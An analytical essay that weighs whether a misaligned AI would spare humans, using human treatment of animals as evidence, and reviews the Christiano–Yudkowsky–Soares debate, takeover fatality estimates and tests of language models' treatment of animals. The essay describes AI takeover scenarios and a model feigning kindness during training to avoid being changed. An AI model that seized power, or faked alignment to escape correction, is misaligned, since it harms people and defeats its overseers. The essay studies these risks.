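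Counting species is the most misleading measure for people wondering about their own future. An AI that kept 10,000 humans alive and killed the rest would have spared the species, but only one person in 800,000. Biomass is hardly better, because an agent can keep many animals alive in terrible conditions. The number of surviving individuals is closer to what people care about, although it also leaves out how they live.

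### Spotty preservation

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the human drive to preserve nature as "spotty". They argue that people preserve the parts of nature that seem beautiful, interesting or valuable by their other standards, and would, if they could, change much of the rest, such as the parasite that eats its host alive. They are not referring to the fact that conservation often loses to other goals, since better technology might remove that conflict.

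*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement, considers an AI that spends a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". That might give people a good life if the AI satisfied each of its preferences separately, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the preferences to interfere with one another, so that the AI would spend its billionth on people it had edited to suit its other tastes. The AI might also interpret the goal strangely. It could hold humanity forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, since they doubt that an AI would acquire such a preference at all.

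The human record clearly supports the claim that people preserve selectively, but its support for the claim about editing is more mixed. People have altered some of the animals they love most, sometimes to the animals' harm. Pugs, for example, often struggle to breathe because breeders chose flat faces. Conservationists, however, have mostly tried to keep wild pandas and gorillas as they are, partly because many people value wildness itself. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people are only beginning to acquire the means to redesign wild species. That is true, so nobody knows how people would use those means.

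Their argument also relies on some similarity between humans and AI. If an AI's mind is as alien as they expect, there is less reason to think that its preferences would be tangled together as human preferences are. They can accept this, because they are answering people who already assume that an AI would have a humanlike wish to preserve things. The objection is serious for those people, who need a reason to assume that an AI would share this wish but not the selectiveness that comes with it in humans.

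### Where would humans stand?

In the invented world of 10,000 species, a charismatic species had a 90% chance of protection and any other species a 5% chance. Even if an AI chose similarly, nobody knows whether it would see humans the way people see pandas or the way they see earwigs. Someone who thought the two equally likely would put humans' chances at about 48%. The biased sample gave the same figure because of how the species were sampled, but here it would rest on only a guess about the AI's preferences.

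Humans would at least differ from every species they have spared, because they can tell an AI what they want, they would have made it, and their writing would have helped train it.

If an AI already cared about what people wanted, their ability to tell it could matter a great deal. People could say that they did not want to live by the values of the 2020s forever, whereas pandas cannot tell zookeepers whether they would rather be somewhere else. Several of the bad outcomes that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine require an AI that never asks or does not listen. But telling an AI what people want does not give it a motive to act on that information, and humans have often conquered other humans whose wishes they understood.

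Humans make AIs, and this matters because developers can influence what an AI wants before it has any power. Pandas had no comparable chance to shape human desires. How well developers can use that chance is a question about training. That an AI would feel grateful to its makers is a guess. Hardly anyone feels indebted to cyanobacteria and their descendants, which produced most of the oxygen people breathe.

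The effect of training data is harder to judge. The data can teach a system what people value, which would be useful to an agent that wanted to help, but it may not make the system share those values. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that an AI would not adopt preferences merely because its data mentions them. If it did, they argue, it would care about hell roughly as much as heaven. This is a fair answer to the idea that exposure alone is enough, but a weaker one to the idea that developers could use the data to reward some values and discourage others. The data also contains a detailed record of how people treat animals, and nobody can say in advance which part of it a system would take as an example.

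An agent might also keep humans because they were useful. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* observes that people could eradicate bees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. This motive requires no affection, but it lasts only as long as the need. Cows are numerous because people want milk and meat. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also from the supplement, argues that there would be far fewer if people could make both more efficiently without cows. Human workers would be safe on these grounds only until machines could do their jobs better.

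Other features of humans could make an AI less likely to spare them. Most of the species people protect live where they are not much in the way, whereas an AI would start expanding on the planet where humans live. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI with modest ambitions could make the Earth uninhabitable while collecting resources, if it did not care about people at all. They also point out that humans who had built one superintelligence could build another to compete with it. That threat would matter to an agent with almost any goal, and no gorilla has ever posed one like it. But an AI could prevent this by controlling the computers needed to train a rival, so the threat is a better reason for keeping power over humans than for killing them.

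## Does kindness seen once suggest that it is common?

Whether a powerful AI left people what they need to live might depend on whether it cared about them even very slightly. Humans care slightly about many animals. The fullest debate about how much that one example shows took place in 2023, in the comments on Soares's essay "Cosmopolitan values don't come free". Soares had argued that humans happened to inherit broad concern for other minds, and that AI will not acquire it automatically. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted this but thought Soares and Yudkowsky were far too confident that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them as raw material.

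### A millionth and a trillionth

Christiano defines *kindness* narrowly, as willingness to spend some resources, however few, on what existing weaker agents want. Breeding cows for their looks is not kind in this sense, because it ignores what the cows want. Filling a galaxy with happy new creatures is not kind either, because the definition covers only agents that already exist. A kind agent need not make large sacrifices. Christiano grants that humans kill cows to get something else they want, but he thinks they would not do it for arbitrarily trivial reasons.

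He measures an agent's kindness roughly by the share of its resources it would spend in this way, and thinks humans collectively would spend much more than a millionth. The world produces roughly $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so a millionth is about $100 million. For someone who earns $50,000 a year, it is five cents. The conservation projects that Guenard and colleagues counted cost nearly $100 million, but many of those protect species for people's sake rather than the animals'. Animal shelters are a better example, and people in rich countries surely spend more than five cents each on them.

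Sparing humans might use much less than a millionth of an AI's resources. Earlier in 2023, in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Most of that gain would come from expanding sooner, since keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month. A trillionth of the world's output is $100 a year. Christiano thinks humans would pay more than that for many odd causes, such as treating fictional characters well.

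Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on weaker agents. Humans, the only smart minds anyone has observed, spend over a millionth. Christiano concluded that anyone so confident that AI will be a million times less kind than humans needs strong reasons. He did not claim to know how often evolution or training produces kind minds.

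### The Texas sharpshooter

Reasoning from one's own traits can be a case of the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. Every intelligent species might look at its own quirks and decide that other minds must share them. Humans who predicted that AI would enjoy art would be making this mistake, because they would not have thought to ask if they did not enjoy art themselves.

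Christiano replies that kindness is different because any evolved species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it. An unkind species would ask too, so humans asking the question does not guarantee an encouraging answer.

This shows that humans did not single out kindness just because they happen to have it, but they may still have defined it to fit themselves. Any species could ask "Will it spare us?", but "Will it help weaker agents in a way that humans would find reasonable?" is much more specific. The sharpshooter objection applies more strongly as the definition of kindness includes more human detail. Soares made roughly this objection. He could imagine many kinds of mind wanting to grant weaker creatures' wishes within some budget, but was much more doubtful that they would do right by those creatures in the way people intuitively mean.

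Another objection is that kindness seems rare *a priori*, and that one example cannot change that view much. Christiano thinks this prior has little support. An animal that devotes a trillionth of its effort to others loses almost nothing, so natural selection hardly acts against such slight kindness. The prior then rests on a guess about which minds are typical, and he trusts one real observation more than that guess.

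He adds that a mind with many messy, unrelated desires has many chances to include a kind one. If each desire independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kind, a mind with 1,000 desires would have about a 63% chance of including at least one kind desire.

But the same reasoning applies to unpleasant desires. One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to protecting the weak would not have another trillionth devoted to watching its enemies suffer. Christiano replied that he was disputing only the claim that AI would be indifferent, and that spite is less useful to an AI in training than it was to our ancestors as they evolved. He may be right about spite, but a thousand random desires could also include a wish to keep people permanently smiling. Messy desires make complete indifference less likely, but they are a weaker reason to expect attention that people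 would welcome.

### A longer list of accidents

Yudkowsky's main reply is that human kindness depended on many accidents. Christiano counts about ten in Yudkowsky's account, including that humans traded favours, were not clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship, and used empathy to understand one another. The most detailed version, *Human Values Are Contingent* in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, suggests that our ancestors needed to predict their neighbours and did so by using their own brains as a model. The brain did not fully separate the feelings it imagined from its own, so people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on a toe.

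Friendship, romance and family love then blurred into general goodwill, because they evolved before humans could work out alliances by explicit reasoning. Aliens that were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might have evolved feelings that tracked exact degrees of kinship instead. Culture mattered too. Yudkowsky and Soares think the Christian belief that God made all people equal helped to end slavery, and they are not sure humans would have reached the same conclusion without it. They would be sad but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think AI is less likely to care than aliens are.

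Christiano thinks a longer list of accidents that could explain human kindness makes it less likely that humans are unusually kind. If kindness came from one rare accident, humans might easily be the only species that had it. But if ten accidents each contributed a little, other species would probably have had some of the same ones, or different ones that nobody has thought of. Kindness was not the reason for choosing humans as the example, so there is no reason to think they had more than their share of these accidents.

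This works if the effects of the accidents add up. Suppose there are 200 possible accidents that each make a species a little kinder, and each happens independently to 5% of species. The average species then has ten, and about 99% of species have between 3 and 18. If humans had ten, they would be quite ordinary, even if no other species had exactly the same ones. With more possible accidents, the differences between species grow in absolute terms but shrink relative to the average. Ten times as many possible accidents would make the average ten times as large but the standard deviation only about three times as large.

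The result is very different if kindness requires every accident on the list:

| Chance that a species has each of ten accidents | Chance of kindness if any one is enough | Chance of kindness if all ten are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 89% | 1 in 10 million |
| 5% | 40% | 1 in 10 trillion |

Christiano says the items on Yudkowsky's list look like separate contributions rather than parts of a special combination. Some do, since people who rarely feel other people's pain can still act kindly out of religious duty or principle. But in parts of the 2025 account, each step depends on the one before. Without the habit of using one's own brain as a model, there would be no imagined pain to leak into one's own feelings, and without that leak there would be no wince. Even religious duty may persuade only people who already have some sympathy. Nobody has traced the history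 of kindness in a second species, so the choice between the two columns is largely a matter of judgement.

The accidents also have to be independent. If all ten depend on being a social animal with helpless young, a mind that was never such an animal could lack them all. Christiano's reasoning is therefore stronger for aliens that evolved than for AI, though he also lists features of machine learning that might produce kindness.

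Soares put numbers on the argument as he understood it. Someone who has seen kindness once might start with about a 50% chance of seeing it again. Learning how much it depended on human history could lower that to perhaps 10%, but not to 0.1%, especially for very weak preferences. Going from 50% to 10% takes evidence of 9 to 1 against kindness, while going from 50% to 0.1% takes about 1,000 to 1. A list of ten accidents could be evidence that strong if kindness required all ten and each had an even chance of happening, but not if any one of them were enough.

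### Are humans kind in this sense?

Soares also doubts that humans meet Christiano's definition. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop and learn the meaning of friendship. He guesses that humans who met a young alien civilisation would likewise teach it about friendship rather than give it what it wanted. If human concern for the weak always comes with a wish to improve them, humans are not an example of the kindness Christiano describes.

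Even an AI that only wanted to satisfy people's preferences might grant every wish, and then only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. It would also have to decide whether to let a baby grow up, although the baby has no preference about it.

Christiano thinks this makes ordinary decency sound much harder than it is. If people tried to help some creatures and found that they hated it, most would try something else. He imagines a weaker species that can talk, wondering whether approaching humans will murder everyone. If the humans have nothing to gain by killing them and care even a little, he thinks the species should not expect "help" as bad as death. Respecting others' preferences usually includes letting them run their own lives. Another commenter added that humans who were unsure how to help could leave the aliens alone. Soares replied that he was less worried about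 help that creatures hate than about creatures who agree to each small step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen.

History has examples of both meddling and restraint. Christians sent missionaries to distant peoples and sometimes converted them by force, partly out of concern for their souls. India, by contrast, bars outsiders from North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have long driven visitors away. These cases involve humans on both sides, so they are only weak evidence about how people would treat aliens or fish. Still, they suggest Soares is right that human concern often comes with a wish to change others, and Christiano is right that it can also mean leaving them alone.

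Soares accepted that people might well have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in exactly the right way. He had started out expecting an AI with random goals to kill people, but by the end of the exchange he had moved somewhat towards thinking it would keep them and warp them instead. He put the chance of this at no less than 1 in 1,000 and said he was still thinking about how far to move.

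Other commenters thought farmed animals were the obvious counterexample. One accepted that humans might spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare but pointed out that they spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs. Another, who hates factory farming and likes chickens, would not mind a future without any chickens. This commenter concluded that Christiano's single example is not as benevolent as he thinks.

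The second commenter's attitude is compatible with kindness in Christiano's sense, which protects existing creatures but does not require anyone to breed more. This is less reassuring if humans are in the chickens' position, because an AI could let everyone alive today live out their lives in comfort and still decide that there should be no next generation.

The point about meat is more serious. Christiano's definition allows for it, because he claims only that humans will be kind when this means giving up almost nothing, and people gain something by eating chickens. But this makes the human example much less reassuring. A species can devote a millionth of its resources to kindness while keeping billions of animals in cages. How humans fared under an equally kind AI would depend mainly on whether the AI had any use for them, or for what they need to live.

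### Kindness after long reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the debate took place, thinks an AI at roughly human level might share something like the human idea of kindness, though he considers it unlikely. Even if it did, he expects its idea to diverge from the human one as the AI becomes more powerful and thinks for longer. He suspects that, after enough reflection, he himself would stop favoring creatures that happened to be alive in 2022 over others that could exist instead.

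He compares this with belief in gods. Someone from an ancient society might be appalled that people in the future do nothing for the gods. Those people do nothing because they no longer believe there are gods to care for, not because they have become callous. An AI might similarly decide that "preferences" or "existing agents" are confused concepts. If it still cared about something humanlike, it might care about an idealised human that no actual person resembles.

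Christiano took this to be a prediction that humans, with enough thought, would replace existing creatures with something better. He doubted that humans would lose even 99% of their kindness in this way. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found it implausible that most people would, on reflection, want to kill others who wished to go on living. He also expected many people to make binding commitments before they had finished reflecting. Habryka said they had missed his main point, which was that different minds would revise the idea of kindness in different and unpredictable directions, most of which he would not endorse.

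Another commenter argued that an AI with any kindness would avoid any line of reflection it could see leading somewhere horrifying. Habryka answered that the result would horrify him but not the AI. His example was people who reason their way to hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves. He finds that process horrifying, but they don't.

The human case can't settle this, because nobody has seen a human mind after a million years of reflection. Moral argument over the past few centuries has mostly increased the number of creatures that people think they should care about, which is mild evidence against Habryka, but those changes are tiny compared with the ones he has in mind. His argument also means that an AI that spared humans in its first year could change its mind in its thousandth, unless it had somehow committed itself to sparing them.

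### The billionaire and the $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky answers people who say that AI will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. An AI might surround the Sun with collectors to capture all of its energy. To leave the Earth its sunlight, the AI would need a gap in the collectors, and would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky points out that the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and that Arnault will not give you $77 just because he is rich.

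Humans could not count on buying the sunlight either. Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if he wanted one and could not get it for less elsewhere. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but not that trading with people is always more profitable than taking their land, as Native Americans found when Europeans arrived.

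Yudkowsky's Arnault example is a good answer to the claim that size alone will protect us. It does not answer Christiano's argument that an AI might want to spare humans, and Yudkowsky did not intend it to. He says that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something, and that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

Several commenters complained that Yudkowsky had chosen a poor example and ignored Christiano's argument. Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so a prediction that he would spare a little for others would have been right. He could not give everyone $77, which would cost more than $600 billion, but an AI would need to spare only one Earth. Humans would also be asking to keep sunlight they already have, which seems easier to grant than a gift.

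In reply, one commenter imagined a future AI explaining that humans have no better claim than the many generations of AI that came between them and it. The AI adds that humans protected only low-value fragments of land for wild primates, mostly for their own pleasure, and did not set Africa aside for them. This is a fair warning against assuming that a charitable agent will choose us. But the commenter leaves out that only humans, among these claimants, would have started the whole process, though an AI might not care about that.

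The sunlight figure also shows how much the exact level of kindness matters. Leaving the gap would take about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output, or just under half a billionth. An AI that lived on the Sun's energy alone could therefore leave the gap if it devoted a billionth of that energy to kindness, but not if it devoted only a trillionth. Christiano makes a similar distinction. He takes seriously the possibility that an AI with a trillionth for kindness would only store records of people's brains, but he does not think that humans have to die at all if the share is a billionth. The human level of a millionth would be more than enough if it carried over to AI.

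An AI that cares slightly about humans might not give them a proportionate share of its resources. A reader commenting on a later post by Greenblatt noted that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents does not spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, but buys only peaches. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with humans in it, other things being equal, but prefer one more galaxy to the survival of the Earth. Greenblatt replied that this is a slight preference rather than slight caring, and that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. That is probably true of most people, but it is untested because nobody has had that choice.

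### Why Christiano still expected many deaths

Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and said that handing over control would probably be a serious and irreversible mistake even if it didn't. Carl Shulman, another researcher, agreed with him almost entirely and compared predictions of near-certain death to climate activists' claims that missing one emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares replied that his earlier essay was only about what a completely indifferent AI would do, and did not try to show that AI would be indifferent.

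Christiano thought some other causes of mass death were more likely than indifference. He worried more that AIs at war with one another would seize what humans need, because a delay of a few days could decide who wins. A fairly weak AI might also kill many people while taking over, to carry out threats or because it could not be sure of controlling them. Or an AI might strongly want something that conflicts with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a data centre. A trillionth's worth of kindness would do little to prevent any of these.

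*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2025) gives rough estimates of what would happen to humans if misaligned AI took over. Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die on average and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either because it cared about them or because other powerful beings would reward it. He also sees about a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or in an industrial race.

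A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions could not honestly put the chance of an AI caring even a little above 10–15%. The two know the same single case but disagree greatly, and nearly all of that disagreement comes from their other beliefs about AI and aliens. Someone who sided with Greenblatt would still have to worry about the takeover itself. Redwood Research estimates that the struggle for power would kill about a quarter of all people on average, even if the AI's later expansion does not wipe out humanity.

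## Does it matter that artificial agents are made differently?

Greenblatt and his sceptical reader disagree largely about how closely an AI's motives would resemble human ones. That depends partly on how AIs and humans come to have their motives.

Human dispositions come mostly from natural selection, and no one ever selected humans for treating gorillas well. People who had more surviving children passed on more of their genes, along with whatever tendencies had helped them. It often helped to win food, territory and rank, but also to care for infants and other relatives, who carry many of the same genes, and to keep a good reputation in a group whose members remembered cheats. Culture later expanded the group that people thought deserved fair treatment.

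Developers make current AI agents in roughly three stages. They first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection written mostly by humans, adjusting the network's billions of numbers to reduce its errors. Then people, or other models standing in for them, compare the network's answers, and further training strengthens the tendencies behind the preferred ones. Finally, the network attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

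These differences do not all affect the value of the human case in the same way:

| Difference | Humans as a guide to AI's appetite for power | Humans as a guide to AI's regard for the weak |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no evolved body, rivals or children | Worse | Worse |
| AI learns from human text | Better | Better |
| Humans reward AI for answers they like | Worse, as AI may be less ambitious | Worse, as AI may be kinder or only seem so |
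| Training rewards finished tasks | Better, as resources help with tasks much as they helped our ancestors | Worse, as kindness may earn nothing |

Rewards from humans have no parallel in our own history, since chimpanzees, as Carlsmith points out, did nothing to steer the evolution of humans.

### Evolved ambition

Some people object that humans seek power only because their ancestors competed for it, and that AI will have no such ancestors. Carlsmith cites versions of this objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun. He replies that it often fails to address the usual argument for expecting AI to seek power, which is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for achieving many different goals. That argument doesn't assume that AI resembles humans, so it would apply even to a machine whose ancestors never competed for power.

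Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for spotting them. The hiders nevertheless learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and later to take a ramp and lock it away before the seekers could use it. The example is modest, because the world was simple and the researchers were not trying to discourage this behaviour. But it shows that task rewards alone can produce a tendency to take control of useful things.

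Carlsmith takes a stronger version of the objection more seriously. Evolution did not select humans for modesty, while developers can try to make AI modest, and training would presumably penalise any power-seeking they could see. However, selecting a system for its behaviour does not determine its motives. Evolution selected humans for passing on genes, but people came to want sex, status and safety, and many use contraception. In a computer simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, creatures evolved among trees that hid them from predators. They became so attached to the trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them.

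Carlsmith says that how often AI training goes wrong in this way is an open empirical question. Human evolution is useful evidence even if AI shares none of our particular desires, because it is a selection process that produced motives different from the ones it rewarded. A system rewarded for modesty or kindness may likewise end up with a different motive.

The objection that artificial agents don't share our ancestry weakens the hopeful inference more than the pessimistic one. Human sympathy grew out of caring for helpless children, and instrumental convergence would not give artificial agents a substitute for it.

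### Competition among AI systems

Natural selection may still shape AI to some extent. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that selection does not need genes, only designs that differ, a way of passing them on, and some designs that spread better than others. AI could meet all these conditions, because companies would run many agents with different goals and restrictions, copy the ones that performed best and drop the rest.

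Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its AI not to get caught. The competitor's AI has more options, so it will usually do at least as well, and other firms will have a reason to copy it. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning only that they spread at others' expense. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, whatever its motives. He also expects AI generations to pass much faster than human ones, perhaps in minutes. A few careful developers would not solve the problem, because less scrupulous agents would outcompete theirs.

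If Hendrycks is right, similar pressures would shape humans and AI, so human behavior is a better guide to how strongly AI would seek power than their different origins suggest. Human behavior might also make us too hopeful about how AI would treat the weak. Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms that led people to cooperate with one another would protect them from AI.

But selection favours whatever spreads, and at present AIs spread when people choose to use them. Breeders have selected dogs for thousands of years, and most dogs are far easier to live with than wolves. Similarly, a firm whose AI cheated customers might lose them. Hendrycks answers that people will gradually stop making these choices. If an AI has run advertising campaigns successfully for a year, a firm that still checks each one will have higher costs than competitors that have stopped checking. His argument is therefore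 weaker for the systems people choose now than for a later period when AIs design and select their successors.

### Rewards for seeming kind

Christiano thinks the case for kindness arising in AI is about as good as it was for humans. Developers train models to imitate humans, who are somewhat kind. Being kind to people is also a very good way for a model to earn rewards, and users strongly expect it to at least appear kind. Our ancestors, by contrast, often gained from being unkind.

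Yudkowsky answers, as Christiano understands him, that such rewards produce only a distorted version of what they reward. Evolution rewarded eating energy-rich food and having sex, and humans invented ice cream and condoms. An AI rewarded for kindness might similarly come to want something that resembled kindness in training but not elsewhere, such as expressions of thanks. Christiano replies that Yudkowsky's own account of human kindness relies on similar and apparently weaker pressures, and that humans stayed kind when their circumstances changed.

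That is a good reply to the claim that distortion is inevitable, but a model with quite different goals would also have a reason to seem kind during training, if it understood that its developers might otherwise change it. A model's good behaviour towards the people who control its rewards is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat people who had lost that power.

The counterargument Christiano found most compelling is that evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were not very clever. People clever enough to work out exactly when kindness benefits them have existed only briefly by evolutionary standards, so selection has had little time to remove the kindness that doesn't. If evolution had kept optimising humans at full strength after they became clever, they might have lost most of that kindness, and AI developers do keep training their systems after the systems become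 clever.

Christiano thinks this argument works only if kindness is a disadvantage in training, because otherwise further training would not select against it. But he agrees that an AI trained for long enough on cases where kindness is a serious liability would eventually stop being kind. Human feedback and training on task success could have opposite effects here. People who compare answers usually prefer the considerate one, but an automatic test of whether a program runs doesn't measure consideration and may reward a system for ignoring somebody's restrictions.

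### How language models judge animals

Nobody can yet observe an AI with power over humans, but researchers can test how language models treat animals. This test is useful because animals, unlike people, don't give rewards in training, so a model that is considerate only to its trainers has no reason to avoid harming an animal.

Human text clearly affects what language models write about animals. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) argued that models which learn which words occur together will reproduce the prejudices in those patterns. "Speciesist" means discriminating against a creature because of its species. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) describes early examples. BERT, a model that fills in missing words, supplied "slaughtered" in sentences about chickens, pigs and turkeys. When researchers asked GPT-3 what pigs are good for, its answer included "pork".

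*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 newer models on 1,003 short statements drafted by a language model and checked by people. In one, the speaker is pleased with a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned 49% of the statements about fur and 28% of those about meat, which roughly follows Western opinion. The test had no human comparison group, and many people would also see nothing wrong with the jacket, so the low total may not mean that the models are harsher toward animals than people are.

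Jotautaitė and colleagues compared seven models with people on questionnaires designed for humans. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more speciesist attitudes, the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while Americans had averaged about 3.6. But when asked which of two sinking boats to save, the models nearly always chose a single human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than American adults had shown.

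A further set of dilemmas offers a possible explanation. People choosing whether to give a medicine to a human or a chimpanzee favoured the human even if the chimpanzee had equal or greater mental abilities. The models favoured neither when abilities were equal, and five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee when it was more capable. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give more weight to mental capacity than to species. They caution that these questionnaires were probably in the models' training data, and that mentioning mental capacity may have made it seem important.

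If that interpretation is correct, it is not very comforting for humans, because a model that saves humans over dogs for being cleverer could also save a still cleverer machine over humans. It would be better for us if AI had copied our loyalty to humans, which critics of speciesism regard as a prejudice.

### What the models do to animals

Models, like people, may behave differently from how they answer questionnaires. Tourists often express concern about animal welfare and then pay for elephant rides. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. Each request came with six to eight options, at least one of which exploited animals. An agent choosing at random would have avoided those options 65% of the time, and no model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest, at 64.7%,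 and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored lowest, at about 19%.

The comparison with chance may overstate how badly the models did. The researchers wrote the harmful option to match the customer's request most closely, so a model could score badly just by giving customers what they asked for. Nobody has tested human travel agents on the same requests. When the instructions described the agency as one that cared about people, animals and places, the models' scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

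*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would use fuel to spare an animal. Nine models each controlled two tractors in a simulated harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 200. Rocks damaged the tractor, and every model avoided nearly all of them, so the models could use the controls.

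One set of instructions told the models that they would be scored partly on their morality, without mentioning animals. Another left morality out. Eight models gave comparable results under both:

| Model | Animals run over when instructions mentioned morality | Animals run over when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
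| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The results without the moral instruction are discouraging for anyone relying on slight kindness. Christiano asks only that an agent spare the weak when doing so uses almost none of its resources. Here a detour usually used about 1% of a tank that never ran dry, and about a fifth of the detours used nothing, yet three of the models ran over every animal they met. But the animals were imaginary, and many kind people would do the same in a video game. Although the models were instructed to treat the shift as real, they often called it a game or a simulation in their written reasoning.

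With the moral instruction, most of the models were willing to give something up to avoid harming an animal. In its written reasoning, Haiku 4.5 called a pig "a living creature" that a moral agent would avoid harming. Without the instruction, it described the pig in the same position as "just an obstacle". The model clearly had the idea that animals matter, but it needed prompting to act on it.

Small changes also had large effects. Removing four lines about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, cut the share of animals that Gemini 2.5 Flash ran over from about 39% to 4%. Turning off Haiku 4.5's step-by-step reasoning while keeping the moral instruction raised its rate from 4.5% to 94.3%. The amount of fuel a detour used also affected some models' rates. Claude Sonnet 5 ran over 17% of the animals when a detour used 1 unit of fuel and about 39% when it used 8.

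People also behave better when someone reminds them of morality, but probably few would go from sparing nearly every animal to sparing none. It is therefore hard to say what disposition a model has, since GPT-5.6 Terra could count as merciful or merciless depending on a line in its instructions.

### Do the models have favourites?

In some tests, models share the human preference for certain animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models went along with about 59% of the sentences about pigs, cows or chickens, but objected to about 95% of those about cats, dogs or dolphins. In a test of moral judgement, the models condemned 69% of the statements about rabbits and 27% of those about sheep.

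The tractor test seems to show the opposite. All nine models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points, and all nine ran over boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues call this a reversal of the earlier pattern and suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property.

The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the "non-farmed" animals in the earlier study were pets and dolphins, whereas the wild ones in the tractor test included opossums, boars and mice. Many people would rank a dog above a pig and a pig above an opossum. Both results would fit a ranking with popular animals first, useful ones second and wild animals with few admirers last, though neither study tested all three groups together.

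The popularity of the animals cannot by itself explain the travel results. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They almost never avoided horse-drawn carriages in New York or the Melbourne Cup, although many people love horses. Brazilek and colleagues found that models were more likely to avoid an activity if welfare concerns made up a larger share of the public discussion about it (a correlation of 0.58). This result is tentative because there were only 13 scenarios, but it suggests that the models had learned which uses of animals people criticise as well as which animals people like.

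Models also answer more accurately about some of the animals that people prefer. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025) tested five models on 21,955 species. They gave the correct Red List category for 51% of mammals but only 34% of amphibians and 19% of plants. But they were better at naming the countries where amphibians live than those where mammals live. Uryu warns that conservationists who rely on such models could continue to neglect the same species. This bias is in the accuracy of answers, however, and a model could answer inaccurately about earwigs without being disposed to harm them.

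None of these studies compares saving a panda with saving an earwig at equal cost. They support the claim that models have picked up some human favourites, but they don't show whether a model would pay more to save a charismatic species than an obscure one.

### Copies of the human case

Humans are the only known minds, except perhaps language models, that can recognise that weaker creatures can suffer and decide what to do about it. Even if language models count as a second case, a second case adds much less evidence if it was copied from the first, as with customs that Tonga and Tuvalu inherited from the same ancestors.

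Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) show in *Alignment midtraining for animals* that a model's regard for animals can depend directly on its training text. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 2,700 artificial documents, such as policy reports in which concern for animals went along with good results. The model then scored 77% on 26 questions about problems such as pesticides and wildlife management, with another model marking its reasoning. A version trained on questions with compassionate answers scored 40%, though it was trained on far less relevant text.

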